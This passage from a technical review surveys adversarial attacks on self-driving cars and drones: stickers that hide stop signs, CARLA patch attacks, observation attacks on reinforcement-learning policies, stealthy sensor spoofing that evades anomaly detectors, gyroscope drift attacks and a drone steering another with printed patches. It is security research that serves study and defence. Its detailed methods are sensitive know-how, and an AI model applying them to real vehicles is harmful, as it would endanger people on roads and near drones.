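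One car model recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which makes five functions. Wang and colleagues computed each of the three attacks on two substitute detectors and tried all six resulting patterns on every function, repeating each of the 30 combinations three times.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which is before passing a stop sign and at the moment of passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

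Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any of their three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for their attacks on unfamiliar networks.

The two remaining combinations worked in all three runs. They used different attack methods, but both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. Neither method hid the speed-limit sign from that car.

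Performance on research networks did not predict these results well. One of the successful methods, the version of Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, had transferred in only 18.9% of cases in its original tests. Jia and colleagues' method had transferred in 89.8% of cases and had worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four models.

The 6.67% is not directly comparable with the 40% that Morgulis and colleagues reported. They screened their signs heavily before printing any. They also wanted the car to misread the signs, so they counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, which Wang and colleagues counted as a success.

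The later study is better evidence of how well published attacks carry over to cars on sale, because it covers more cars and more methods. Both studies measured only what the sign-recognition system reported, not whether the car then drove through an intersection or exceeded the speed limit.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues investigated why the attacks failed so often and found a design feature they call spatial memorisation. Once the system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed that location. Ordinary object tracking also bridges gaps in detection, but typically for no more than three seconds.

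To test for this feature, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and then took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there, even after a minute.

Spatial memorisation affects hiding and faking in opposite ways. Suppose a car has $n$ separate opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others. To hide the sign, the attack must succeed every time, because one correct detection is enough for the system to store it:

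$$P(\text{hidden}) = p^n$$

An attacker who wants the car to report a sign that does not exist needs only one success. The attempt fails only if all $n$ opportunities fail, which happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{faked}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the sign stays hidden in about 35% of approaches, while a faked sign appears in nearly all of them. For equal $p$, hiding is never easier than faking, because hiding must succeed every time and faking needs to succeed only once. The gap is larger with $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, where hiding works in about 3% of approaches and faking in about 97%.

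Success rates usually vary with distance, so Wang and colleagues multiply the rates measured at different distances instead of raising a single rate to a power. The number of opportunities is about $d/(vt)$, where $d$ is the distance from which the car can normally detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the time the system needs to store a detection.

They applied this model to the three attacks, using new outdoor measurements of printed patterns. The table shows the attacks' success against the networks the team used to compute them, alongside the results from the real cars.

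| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memorisation | Combinations that worked on real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 6.6% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 45.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues' method | 47.5% | 5.2% | 0 of 10 |

Average success rates obscure the distances at which hiding attacks fail. Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign in every frame at 25–30 m but in only 10% of frames at 5–10 m, where the car would detect the sign and store it. When Wang and colleagues tried the three attacks on six other research networks, the average success rate was 39.1% per frame, and 12.6% after they accounted for the car memorising signs.

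Faking a sign looks far more promising for an attacker than hiding one. Zhao and colleagues also designed a pattern that makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. With memorisation, its estimated success was 87.6% on the original network and 64.2% on the six others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for their hiding attack. Wang and colleagues did not try faked signs on the commercial cars, so these figures remain predictions.

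Memorisation cannot explain every failed attack on real cars. The one model that did not store signs resisted all six patterns, and the model that failed to detect its stop sign did store them. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor. The patterns may also fail to transfer because the commercial networks differ too much from the research networks.

Assuming independence also exaggerates the effect. A pattern that fools a network in one frame will often fool it in the next, because the print, the light and the network are the same. In the extreme case where an attack works at every opportunity or at none, hiding and faking both succeed with probability $p$. The results on the cars hint at this kind of dependence, since every combination gave the same outcome in all three runs.

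The low test speed probably made hiding harder too. If a car can detect a sign from 30 m and needs a full second to store it, it has about 13 chances to do so at 5 mph but only about two at 35 mph. With $p = 0.9$, the formula gives a hiding rate of about 25% at the lower speed and 81% at the higher one. The 6.67% may understate what the same patterns would achieve in normal traffic, although a higher speed would not help a pattern that never fools the network.

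### Whole driving agents in a simulator

The commercial tests covered sign recognition that only feeds a dashboard display, so they don't show what happens when a network's output affects driving. In 2025, Wong and colleagues tested this with three agents from the public CARLA Leaderboard competition. TCP and NEAT predict waypoints and pass them to a PID controller, while the network in Rails outputs driving commands directly. The agents were not modified for the main tests, so each attack had to work against an agent's complete code.

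Wong and colleagues placed simulated patches at two locations in a virtual town, a straight road and a right turn. In their study, the attacker knows the parameters of the network that processes camera images, but cannot change the GPS signal or any of the software. Without a patch, all three agents drove both routes with no violations.

One set of patches aimed to stop the car. For a network that predicts waypoints, this means minimising

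$$\sum_i \|(x_i, y_i)\|^2,$$

where $(x_i, y_i)$ is the position of waypoint $i$ relative to the car. Waypoints close to the car mean that it should hardly move. For a network that outputs commands, the patch maximises braking instead.

The stopping attack made all three agents halt on the straight road and fail to complete the route. The patch had to be corrected for the simulator's lighting, which bleached its colours. Against TCP, neither an uncorrected patch nor one made of random noise stopped the car. Three repetitions gave the same results.

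Wong and colleagues tested another set of patches on TCP and NEAT. These were meant to steer the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road, or straight ahead where it should turn right. The patches changed the direction that the networks predicted, but both cars stayed on course.

Wong and colleagues switched off parts of the agents to find out what had cancelled the attack. Both agents have the GPS rule described earlier, which can override the network's direction. With this rule disabled, the patches made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still made its turn correctly, which they attribute to its PID controller.

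They then replaced the networks' prediction with a constant command to turn. The GPS rule overrode even this command while it was active. With the rule off, the controllers passed the command on and the cars left their lanes. NEAT's controller can therefore pass on a large, steady error, which suggests that the patch's error was too small or too brief. The team also calculated that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the town.

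The rule itself may explain the difference between stopping and steering. It compares directions, so it has nothing to correct when the network predicts the right direction but almost no movement. An independent check protects a car only against the kind of error it measures. Stopping is often the safer failure, but a car that stops in moving traffic can still cause a crash.

These results come from a simulator, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, no deployed vehicle uses the agents they tested. The results also depend on a trustworthy GPS signal. The study is still informative about control because it identifies the code that cancelled the attack and shows what happened without it.

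### Rare successes in a large fleet

A low average success rate may still be too high when a manufacturer sells hundreds of thousands of cars with the same software. The 6.67% is an average over attacks, signs and car models, not the chance that a particular car will miss a particular sign. On the vulnerable car, the two patterns that worked succeeded in every run, though each was tested only three times.

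Such failures would be concentrated in one place and one model, because an altered sign stays up and every passing car of the vulnerable model encounters it. If 10,000 cars pass in a day and 1% are of that model, about 100 could miss the sign. The five brands on Wang and colleagues' list each sold between about 365,000 and 1.9 million cars in the United States in 2023. These figures cover all of a brand's models, so they are only an upper limit on how many of its cars sold that year share the weakness.

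The argument is sound for missed signs, but it does not by itself establish that many accidents would result. In the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, the failure was a missing symbol on a display, and a human driver can still recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. The risk is greater in a car that reacts to signs automatically, particularly if nobody is watching the road.

An attacker with access to one car of a given model can also test patterns on it and discard those that fail. A pattern that works may then work on every other car with the same software. The average result across published attacks is therefore a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who concentrates on a single model.

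## What changes when the network's output moves the vehicle?

When a network's output steers the vehicle, each error changes where the vehicle goes and therefore what its sensors record next. An attacker can then target a whole drive or flight without making any single output badly wrong. In a car that only displays the signs it recognises, by contrast, a misread stop sign doesn't affect the next camera image.

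### Lowering the return

A perception attack raises the loss on one output, which has a known right answer. A control policy often has no single right answer, since there are many good ways to fly around a tree. Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, therefore scores the results of actions. Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that earns a positive reward for getting closer to its destination and a negative one for a collision. The return adds up the rewards from time $t$ onwards:

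$$R_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i \, r_{t+i}$$

Here $r_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps later, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Training increases the expected return, and an attack on the policy is meant to reduce it.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) describes such attacks with a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The state-adversarial version adds an attacker who replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, from a permitted set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The policy chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, but the vehicle moves from $s$. For example, a car given a false GPS position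 may hit a wall by following a route that would be safe from that position.

For a fixed policy, the expected return under the strongest possible attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The bracket contains the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The attacker chooses the false state $\hat s$ that minimizes the average of this sum. Because the sum includes $\tilde V(s')$, the best attack may cause a harmless action now if that action leads to a state where a later error does more damage. The objective of a perception attack on a single image has no term for the value of later states.

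Such an attack can make a good policy perform worse than a random one. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the best ordinary policy gets no reward under attack, because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for a different action. A random policy still gets some reward, since its actions don't depend on what it observes.

They also prove a limit on the damage:

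$$\max_s \big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the expected return without an attack. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures how much the false state changes the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). The constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right] \max|R|$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 19,800 times the largest absolute reward, but two returns can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only when $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is below about 0.01. It supports training policies to act similarly in similar states, but it guarantees little about a particular vehicle.

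*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the victim as an agent that follows a different policy, $\pi(a \mid h(s))$, where $h$ is the attacker's change to the observation. An attacker who changes observations can therefore cause only actions that the original policy would take in one of the permitted false states. An attacker who changes the actions directly doesn't have this limit.

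### Pixel changes in video games

In 2017, Huang and colleagues ran the first test of adversarial examples on trained policies. They used three learning algorithms to train policies to play four Atari games from screen images, then altered the images with the fast gradient sign method. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the score by half or more.

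The attack treated the policy's preferred action as the correct answer and altered each input separately to raise the loss on that action. The scores fell even though the attack did not calculate the return, so an attacker can do serious damage with a method borrowed from perception, without planning ahead.

A change of 0.001 is too small for a physical attack. Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, and converting the altered images to that format removed the difference. The attacker would have to change the pixel values after the camera had produced them. Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by large amounts, which is closer to what a patch does, and this lowered the scores most. In one example from the game Pong, the attack added a false ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball.

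Attacks computed on one policy also worked against others. They were weaker when the two policies had been trained with different algorithms, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

An attacker who calculates a new change for every image must also keep up with the victim. At 60 images per second, that leaves about 17 milliseconds for each. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) instead computed one change in advance and added it to every image, which took 0.027 milliseconds per image. In three Atari games, changes of at most 0.01 per pixel reduced the return by up to 100%. A printed patch must also work on every image without being recalculated, because nobody can reprint it between images.

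Speed is a bigger problem for an attacker who doesn't have the policy's parameters. Such an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time and comparing the outputs, but this takes two queries per pixel, or 30,720 for an image of 160 by 96. In *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reduced the number by testing a random sample of pixels and then concentrating on the neighbours of the influential ones. They also computed changes for a few important images and reused them on similar images that followed. In one experiment, they used a printed patch against a toy robot that navigated by camera, which they believe was the first adversarial attack on a physical robot whose policy was trained by reinforcement learning.

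### How a constant error becomes displacement

Suppose a drone should hover at position $x = 0$. Its controller sets the drone's velocity to $-k$ times the measured position, with a gain of $k = 1$ per second. An attack adds a constant error of $b = 0.5$ m to the measurement. The drone then moves according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k(x + b), \qquad x(t) = -b\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right)$$

The drone is 0.32 m off course after one second and 0.475 m after three, which is 95% of its final displacement of 0.5 m. The measured position at 0.5 m is zero, so the controller makes no further correction. A higher gain only makes the drone reach that point sooner. A PID controller, which also responds to accumulated error, does not prevent the displacement because it accumulates error from the same false measurement.

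If the error keeps its size but changes sign every $h$ seconds, the drone begins to move one way and the next error sends it back, so it swings back and forth by at most $b \tanh(kh/2)$. When the sign changes every tenth of a second, this limit is 2.5 cm.

Both attacks make every measurement wrong by 0.5 m, so a test on separate images would give them the same score, even though one moves the drone twenty times as far as the other. For a vehicle under closed-loop control, researchers need to know whether the errors on successive images point in the same direction.

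Feedback is better at correcting a disturbance to the motion itself, such as wind. If a constant push adds $d = 0.5$ m/s to the drone's velocity and the measurement is correct, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -kx + d$$

and the drone settles $d/k$ off course, again 0.5 m. Doubling the gain now halves the displacement, and a PID controller can remove it completely. The correct measurement reveals the displacement, which a biased measurement hides. An attacker who disturbs the motion therefore has to overcome the controller's corrections, while one who biases the measurement uses them.

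### Changing the pixels that steer a drone

DroNet outputs a steering angle and a probability of collision, so the pixels in an image can directly affect a drone's movement. *An Open Source and Open Hardware Deep Learning-powered Visual Navigation Engine* (2019) explains that the steering output sets how fast the drone turns and the collision output sets its forward speed. Both pass through a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid changes. The filter weakens an error in a single image but lets a constant error through.

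*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Deep-Learning-Based Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Tian et al., 2022) presents the main attack on DroNet, which Marcello (2025) explains in slides of the same title. The attacker knows the network's parameters and changes camera images as they travel over Wi-Fi. The images can be changed in transit because, in the original DroNet design, the drone sends them to a laptop that runs the network.

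Tian and colleagues developed two attacks. The faster one calculates how strongly each pixel affects the two outputs and changes the most influential pixels in a single step. The slower one searches for the smallest change that moves the output by at least a chosen amount $\tau$:

$$\min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|F(x') - F(x)\|_2 \ge \tau$$

$F(x)$ is the pair of outputs for the original image $x$, and $x'$ is the altered image. The slower attack succeeded on every image at $\tau = 0.1$, on 98.45% at $\tau = 0.5$ and on 89.15% at $\tau = 1$.

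The slower attack is untargeted in the usual sense, like the faster one, although Tian and colleagues call it targeted. The attacker chooses only the size of the error. Suppose DroNet outputs a steering value of 0 and a collision probability of 0.1. With $\tau = 0.5$, the attack succeeds if the steering value becomes 0.5 or −0.5, which would turn the drone one way or the other, or if the collision probability rises to 0.6, which would slow it down.

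An attacker who cannot choose the direction of the error cannot command the drone. The direction may also change from one image to the next, so that the errors partly cancel. Hanfeld and colleagues warned that such an attack might even improve the network's performance. The formula measures the change from the network's own output, so if that output was wrong, the attack may move it closer to the truth. They made their own flying patches targeted for this reason.

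Computation time further limits the slower attack, which took about 7.4 seconds per image on a workstation with four graphics processors, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the faster one. A drone moving at 1 m/s would travel more than seven metres during the slower calculation. The success rates come from stored images, so they show that DroNet's outputs are easy to change but not where a drone would fly as a result.

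Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on flight in simulation. Their drone used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to plan its path around obstacles. An attack that repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps reduced the share of obstacle courses the drone completed from 97% to 35%, even though the attacker did not choose where it should go. An untargeted attack can therefore be enough to make a mission fail, but stealing a drone or luring it somewhere requires control over its direction.

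### Making false images and false sensor data agree

Many drones combine data from several sensors to estimate their state (position, velocity and orientation). They commonly use an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the drone's motion and corrects the prediction whenever new measurements arrive. An anomaly detector can raise an alarm when predictions and measurements differ too much.

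An attack on the camera is harder to hide when the network's output moves the vehicle. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023), in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, simulated a drone that follows a ground vehicle, or lands on it, by locating a printed marker on its roof. When they falsified only the images, the drone's position according to the images conflicted with its position according to its other sensors. In one of the two tasks, a standard statistical detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raised the alarm 79% of the time at a deviation of 0.4 m, and every time at 0.6 m or more.

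The successful version falsified the camera and sensor data together, replacing both with roughly what would have been recorded without the deviation. The deviation started very small and grew in a way consistent with the drone's dynamics. When the drone was following a ground vehicle, it ended up to 3 m off course, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view. In the landing task, the deviation reached 1 m. Both the statistical detector and one based on a neural network raised alarms at about their normal false-alarm rate.

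Khazraei and colleagues define stealth in terms of every possible detector, including those they did not test. An attack is $\epsilon$-stealthy if, for every detector,

$$p^{\mathrm{TD}} \le p^{\mathrm{FA}} + \epsilon$$

where $p^{\mathrm{TD}}$ is the probability of an alarm during an attack and $p^{\mathrm{FA}}$ is the probability of a false alarm. With a small $\epsilon$, a detector that uses only the falsified data does hardly better than chance. The attacker has to be patient, however. When the attack began with a larger deviation, alarm rates rose to between 26% and 79%, depending on the task and the detector.

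This attack differs from an adversarial example because the vision software found the marker with a conventional filter, not a neural network, and the altered images actually showed the marker in the wrong place. The attacker also had to read and replace all the relevant data on its way to the controller. Someone who holds up a printed pattern changes only what the camera records, so the results for altered images alone are a better guide to that case. Even those results apply only where the camera's data can be checked against other measurements, and a drone following a person may have no other measurement of where that person is.

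An attacker does not always need to know how the state estimator works. In *Predictable by Design, Vulnerable by Nature*, Kim, Narendran and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to imitate a drone's estimator from its recorded inputs and outputs. They then trained a second network to produce false sensor values that would mislead the imitation without raising an alarm. They used those values against the real estimator, which makes this another transfer attack.

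The false values caused deviations of up to tens of metres, and of up to 2.5 m when the attack evaded SAVIOR, an advanced anomaly detector. The experiments included real quadrotors flying indoors, one of them around a triangle with two sides of 1 m. The attacker needs access to the drone's software to observe and replace sensor messages, so the study provides little evidence about attackers without that access.

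### The lag between fast control and slow correction

An attack on a drone's gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation, exploits the delay before the drone corrects the sensor's errors. In PX4 and ArduPilot, the two main open-source autopilots, gyroscope readings reach the motor controller almost immediately. The state estimator removes errors in those readings much more slowly, because it relies on satellite positions that arrive only a few times per second. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim studied what an attacker could do during this delay.

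Suppose the gyroscope falsely registers a slow, steady roll to the right. The controller rolls the drone to the left to keep the reading at zero, so the drone keeps tilting at a constant rate. Tilt directs part of the thrust sideways. Until something corrects the error, the sideways acceleration grows in proportion to time, the speed with its square and the distance with its cube. Sato and colleagues' car drifted out of its lane with the same pattern of growth.

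The estimator is slow to find a gyroscope error because no other sensor measures rotation rate directly. It has to infer the error from its effects, as the wrong tilt produces a wrong velocity and then a wrong position. An accelerometer error is easier to find because the estimator can compare the resulting velocity with the one from satellite data. Han and Kim simulated each kind of error 50 times, choosing the sizes so that both had the same physical effect in the first second. The estimator began to correct the accelerometer error after 0.14 seconds and the gyroscope error after 2.46 seconds. The average peak deviation was 2.2 m for the accelerometer error and 404.5 m for the gyroscope error.

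Causing drift is much easier than steering. Han and Kim trained an attacker by reinforcement learning to bring a hovering drone into a region of 10 m radius, starting from 220 m away. The attacker could observe the drone's movement from outside but not its software. They compared it with three simpler strategies in simulation:

| How the attacker chose the false rotation | Simulated flights | Drone reached the region |
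|---|---|---|
| At random | 24 | 0% |
| One constant value, aimed at the region | 24 | 0% |
| Recalculated from the drone's position and heading | 24 | 20.8% |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 1,200 | 85.1% |

The random strategy failed to produce a consistent drift, as expected from the hovering example. The constant strategy failed because the estimator gradually learned the error and subtracted it, which nothing in the hovering example did. Against such an estimator, the attacker has to keep changing the error while still pushing the drone in a consistent direction. The trained attacker had a memory that helped it do this. Zhang and colleagues' formal analysis excludes attackers with memory, because it assumes that the false observation depends only on the current state.

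The attacker also worked on ArduPilot without further training. Its success rate was between 70.8% and 87.5% on eight simulated aircraft types and 54.2% on a ninth, whose control system is built differently. The lower rate on the ninth supports the explanation that the attack depends on the structure of the control system.

Han and Kim then made seven outdoor flights with two real drones, starting about 52 m from the centre of the target region. The drone entered the region on every flight, after 13.7 seconds on average. The team added the false rotation through a software message, and the attacker in these tests used data from the drone's own sensors. An outsider would need a physical way to disturb the gyroscope, such as sound or laser light, and equipment to track the drone. The flights are good evidence that a real drone responds as the simulation predicts, but they don't show whether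 an outsider could carry out the whole attack.

### Changing the commands

An attacker with deeper access can change the vehicle's actions directly instead of its observations. Salehi and Pattabiraman's attacker, for example, overwrites a drone's commands in memory. But the controller still observes the resulting movement correctly and can respond to it.

He and Mori (2024) compared attacks on observations and actions using a simple driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy withstood manipulated sensor data but was vulnerable to direct changes to its actions. This fits the limit described earlier, since false observations can only produce actions that the policy would take in some other situation. He and Mori chose the policy for its simplicity, so the result may not hold for a large network that processes camera images.

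Cars can have learned control policies too. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared three control designs on the same vehicle in the CARLA simulator. The modular agent steered with a conventional feedback controller, while the end-to-end agent used a learned policy. The feature-fused agent also used a learned policy, but it received a few numbers from conventional software, such as the car's speed and its deviation from the path, instead of camera images. An earlier study from the group, *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, had compared only the modular and end-to-end designs.

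Each agent had to overtake six slower cars on a freeway. The attacker tried to cause a side collision by changing the steering at the moments when the cars were close together. It was another policy trained by reinforcement learning, and it did not know how the agents worked inside. It could add a disturbance $\delta_t$ of limited size to the agent's steering adjustment $\Delta a_t$:

$$a_t = (1 - \eta)(\Delta a_t + \delta_t) + \eta \, a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon$$

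Here $a_t$ is the steering command, and $\eta = 0.9$ means that each command keeps 90% of the previous one. A disturbance lasting one 0.1-second step therefore changes the command by only a tenth of the disturbance's size. If the attacker repeats it for a second and the agent does not react, the change grows to 65% of that size. Like DroNet's filter, the smoothing protects against brief disturbances more than lasting ones.

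With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker's disturbance can be as large as an agent's strongest adjustment, and so can cancel it. Under this attack, the end-to-end agent's average driving reward fell about 84%, from 345.76 to 55.28. The damage increased sharply somewhere between $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$.

No design was best at every attack strength. The modular agent coped well with small disturbances but became highly vulnerable to large ones. The feature-fused agent was also stable under small disturbances but deteriorated sharply beyond a threshold. The end-to-end agent was less precise in normal driving and under weak attacks, but withstood strong attacks better. The modular agent's results make sense for a feedback controller, which can correct a disturbance as long as it has enough steering left to counter it. Wu and colleagues attribute the end-to-end agent's resilience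 to the ability of policies trained by reinforcement learning to adapt to stronger disturbances.

These results count against the idea that a learned policy is always easier to misdirect than a modular system. However, they come from one freeway scenario, to which all the agents had been tuned, and from an attacker with access to the steering. A policy that withstands interference with its steering may still fail when an attacker changes its camera images, because the policy itself then chooses the wrong actions. Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied that danger for cars in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*. They note that earlier targeted attacks on such policies required constant access to the agent's observations, while earlier attacks using physical objects were untargeted.

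## Can one drone steer another with printed patterns?

A printed object can mislead a vehicle only while it is in view of the vehicle's camera. An attacker can leave the object where cars will pass, but drones don't follow lanes. In 2022, Hanfeld and colleagues therefore proposed mounting the pattern on a second drone, which can fly into the victim's view and stay there. They wrote that the attacker drone would achieve "full control" over the victim by choosing which pattern to show.

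In a poster, Hanfeld and colleagues proposed that an attack on drones should work in the physical world, take account of low-power hardware and exploit the way a quadrotor moves. They carried out this plan in two papers in 2023. In the first, written for a workshop, they computed a single patch and tested it on stored images. In the second, they added more patches and flew two real drones.

Earlier patches were fixed in place. Hanfeld and colleagues cite work by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who used them to mislead software that estimates how far a camera has travelled. The patches distorted the estimate badly, but an attacker who uses fixed patches has to guess the victim's route.

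### The victim

The targeted drone is a Crazyflie, a 27 g research quadrotor measuring 10 cm across. It runs PULP-Frontnet, the network that estimates a person's position and the direction they face. Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues (2021, *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation*) trained it on pictures of six people in a room where motion-capture cameras recorded everyone's true position. On pictures of four other people, its average error was about 0.2 m in distance and 0.2 m sideways.

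In Palossi and colleagues' flight software, the drone tries to hover 1.3 m in front of the person. If $\vec p_H$ is the person's estimated position and $\vec e_H$ is an arrow of length one in the direction they face, the drone's goal is

$$\vec p\,' = \vec p_H + 1.3\,\vec e_H$$

The software then asks for the velocity

$$\vec v = \frac{\vec p\,' - \vec p_D}{\tau} + \vec v_H,$$

where $\vec p_D$ is the drone's position, $\tau$ is the time allowed for reaching the goal and $\vec v_H$ is the person's estimated velocity. A cap limits the speed to 1 m/s.

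PULP-Frontnet outputs a position estimate without a confidence score, and it has no output for "nobody is there." If the camera is pointed at an empty room, with or without a strange pattern in it, the network still produces a position, and the drone still gets a setpoint.

A patch that travels with the victim can also do something that a constant measurement error cannot. In the hovering example earlier, a constant error moved the drone to a new resting point, because the measured position changed as the drone moved. Suppose instead that the attacker drone keeps the patch at the same place in the victim's picture. The network then keeps reporting a person at the same offset, however far the victim has already flown. If the false reading always puts the goal $c$ metres away and the controller has gain $k$, then

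$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kc, \qquad x(t) = kct,$$

and the victim never arrives. Palossi and colleagues' controller would make the effect stronger. A false person who always stays a metre ahead of a moving drone appears to be walking, so the software would add that walking speed to its command, and the drone would accelerate until it reached the cap. The attacker drone would have to fly just as fast to keep the patch in view.

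### Computing the patch and its place together

The attacker first chooses some target poses, which are false positions for the network to report. In the main tests there were two, both 1 m ahead of the victim, one of them 1 m to the left and the other 1 m to the right. For a single patch $P$, Hanfeld and colleagues minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal S}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\| \bar p_k - f_\theta\big(\mathrm{place}(C, P, T_k)\big) \big\|_2$$

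Here $\mathcal S$ is a set of camera images, $\bar p_k$ is the $k$-th target position and $f_\theta$ is the network. "Place" pastes the patch into image $C$ at the position and size given by $T_k$. The loss is the distance between the attacker's target position and the network's output, averaged over the images and summed over the targets. Because the images show people in different places, the patch has to work wherever the real person stands.

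The targets specify the false person's position but not the direction the person faces. With a controller like that of Palossi and colleagues, the attacker would therefore not fully control where the drone goes, because it flies to the side that the false person seems to face.

Each placement is a matrix with a scale $s$ and a shift $(t_x, t_y)$:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} s & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & s & t_y \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

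A point $(u, v)$ on the patch lands at $(su + t_x,\; sv + t_y)$ in the image. The scale $s$ and the shift $(t_x, t_y)$ correspond to positions the attacker drone can fly to. A larger $s$ means the attacker is closer to the victim, and a change in the shift means it has moved sideways, up or down.

The general form of the matrix also contains a rotation, which Hanfeld and colleagues fixed at zero. To show a tilted patch, the attacker drone would have to hold a roll angle, which makes a multirotor slide sideways. It can turn freely about its vertical axis, however, and the second paper uses this to switch between patches.

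The placement step is differentiable, so a gradient can pass through it, as it could through Athalye and colleagues' rendering of solid objects. Here the result also changes smoothly with $s$, $t_x$ and $t_y$. The attacker can therefore calculate how the network's output would change if a patch pixel were slightly brighter or if the patch were flown slightly further to the left. Hanfeld and colleagues took the placement step from Thys and colleagues, who in 2019 computed a patch that hides people from a detector. Thys and colleagues chose the placements at random and optimised only the pattern. The attacker controls where a flying patch goes, so its placement is worth optimising too.

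Random disturbances during the calculation made the result more robust, as in expectation over transformation. Hanfeld and colleagues varied the placement slightly and added noise to the images. For the flights, they also randomly distorted the patch's perspective to imitate a sheet bending and shaking in the airflow.

### Several patches on one drone

In the formula above, the same patch has to work for every target. In the second paper, Hanfeld and colleagues let the attacker drone carry up to four patches, one on each side of a box, so that the victim sees at most one at a time. With $M$ patches and $K$ targets, the calculation needs $M \times K$ placements and a rule for which patch to use for each target.

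They handle the choice with a softmin, a smooth version of taking the smallest value. If patch $m$ has loss $L_m$ for some target, its weight and the combined loss are

$$w_m = \frac{e^{-L_m}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}, \qquad \mathbb E(L) = \sum_m w_m L_m$$

Suppose that two patches have losses of 0.1 and 1.1 for the target "person on the left". Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The gradient of the combined loss with respect to $L_m$ is $w_m(1 + \mathbb E(L) - L_m)$, so a small improvement to the better patch lowers the combined loss about thirteen times as much as the same improvement to the worse one. Optimisation therefore mostly improves the better patch for this target, and the other can specialise in a different one. A strict minimum would give the worse patch no gradient, so a patch that happened to start badly could never improve.

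Hanfeld and colleagues compared three ways to calculate the patches and their placements. One of them, joint optimisation, uses gradients to adjust both at the same time. It is fast, but a gradient only shows which small changes help, so the search can settle on a mediocre placement when a much better one lies elsewhere in the image.

Split optimisation alternates between patches and placements. It improves the patches with the placements fixed, then compares the current placements with many random ones and keeps the best. It then assigns patches to targets by a random draw that favours patches with a low loss. Hybrid optimisation runs the joint method first, then refines the placements using random restarts while keeping the patterns fixed.

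### How the attacker drone decides where to fly

The optimisation produces a short catalogue. Each entry contains a patch, a position relative to the victim and the false position that the victim's network should output as a result. The attacker policy uses the catalogue to generate flight commands. For each entry, it calculates the setpoint that the victim's controller would produce if the network output exactly that false position. It selects the entry whose setpoint is nearest to where the attacker wants the victim to be. It then converts the patch's position in the image into a position in the room and sends the attacker drone there, turned so that the selected patch faces the victim's camera.

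To move the victim half a metre further left, for example, the attacker's policy will probably choose an entry that makes the network report a person on the left. The policy recalculates from each new position as the victim moves.

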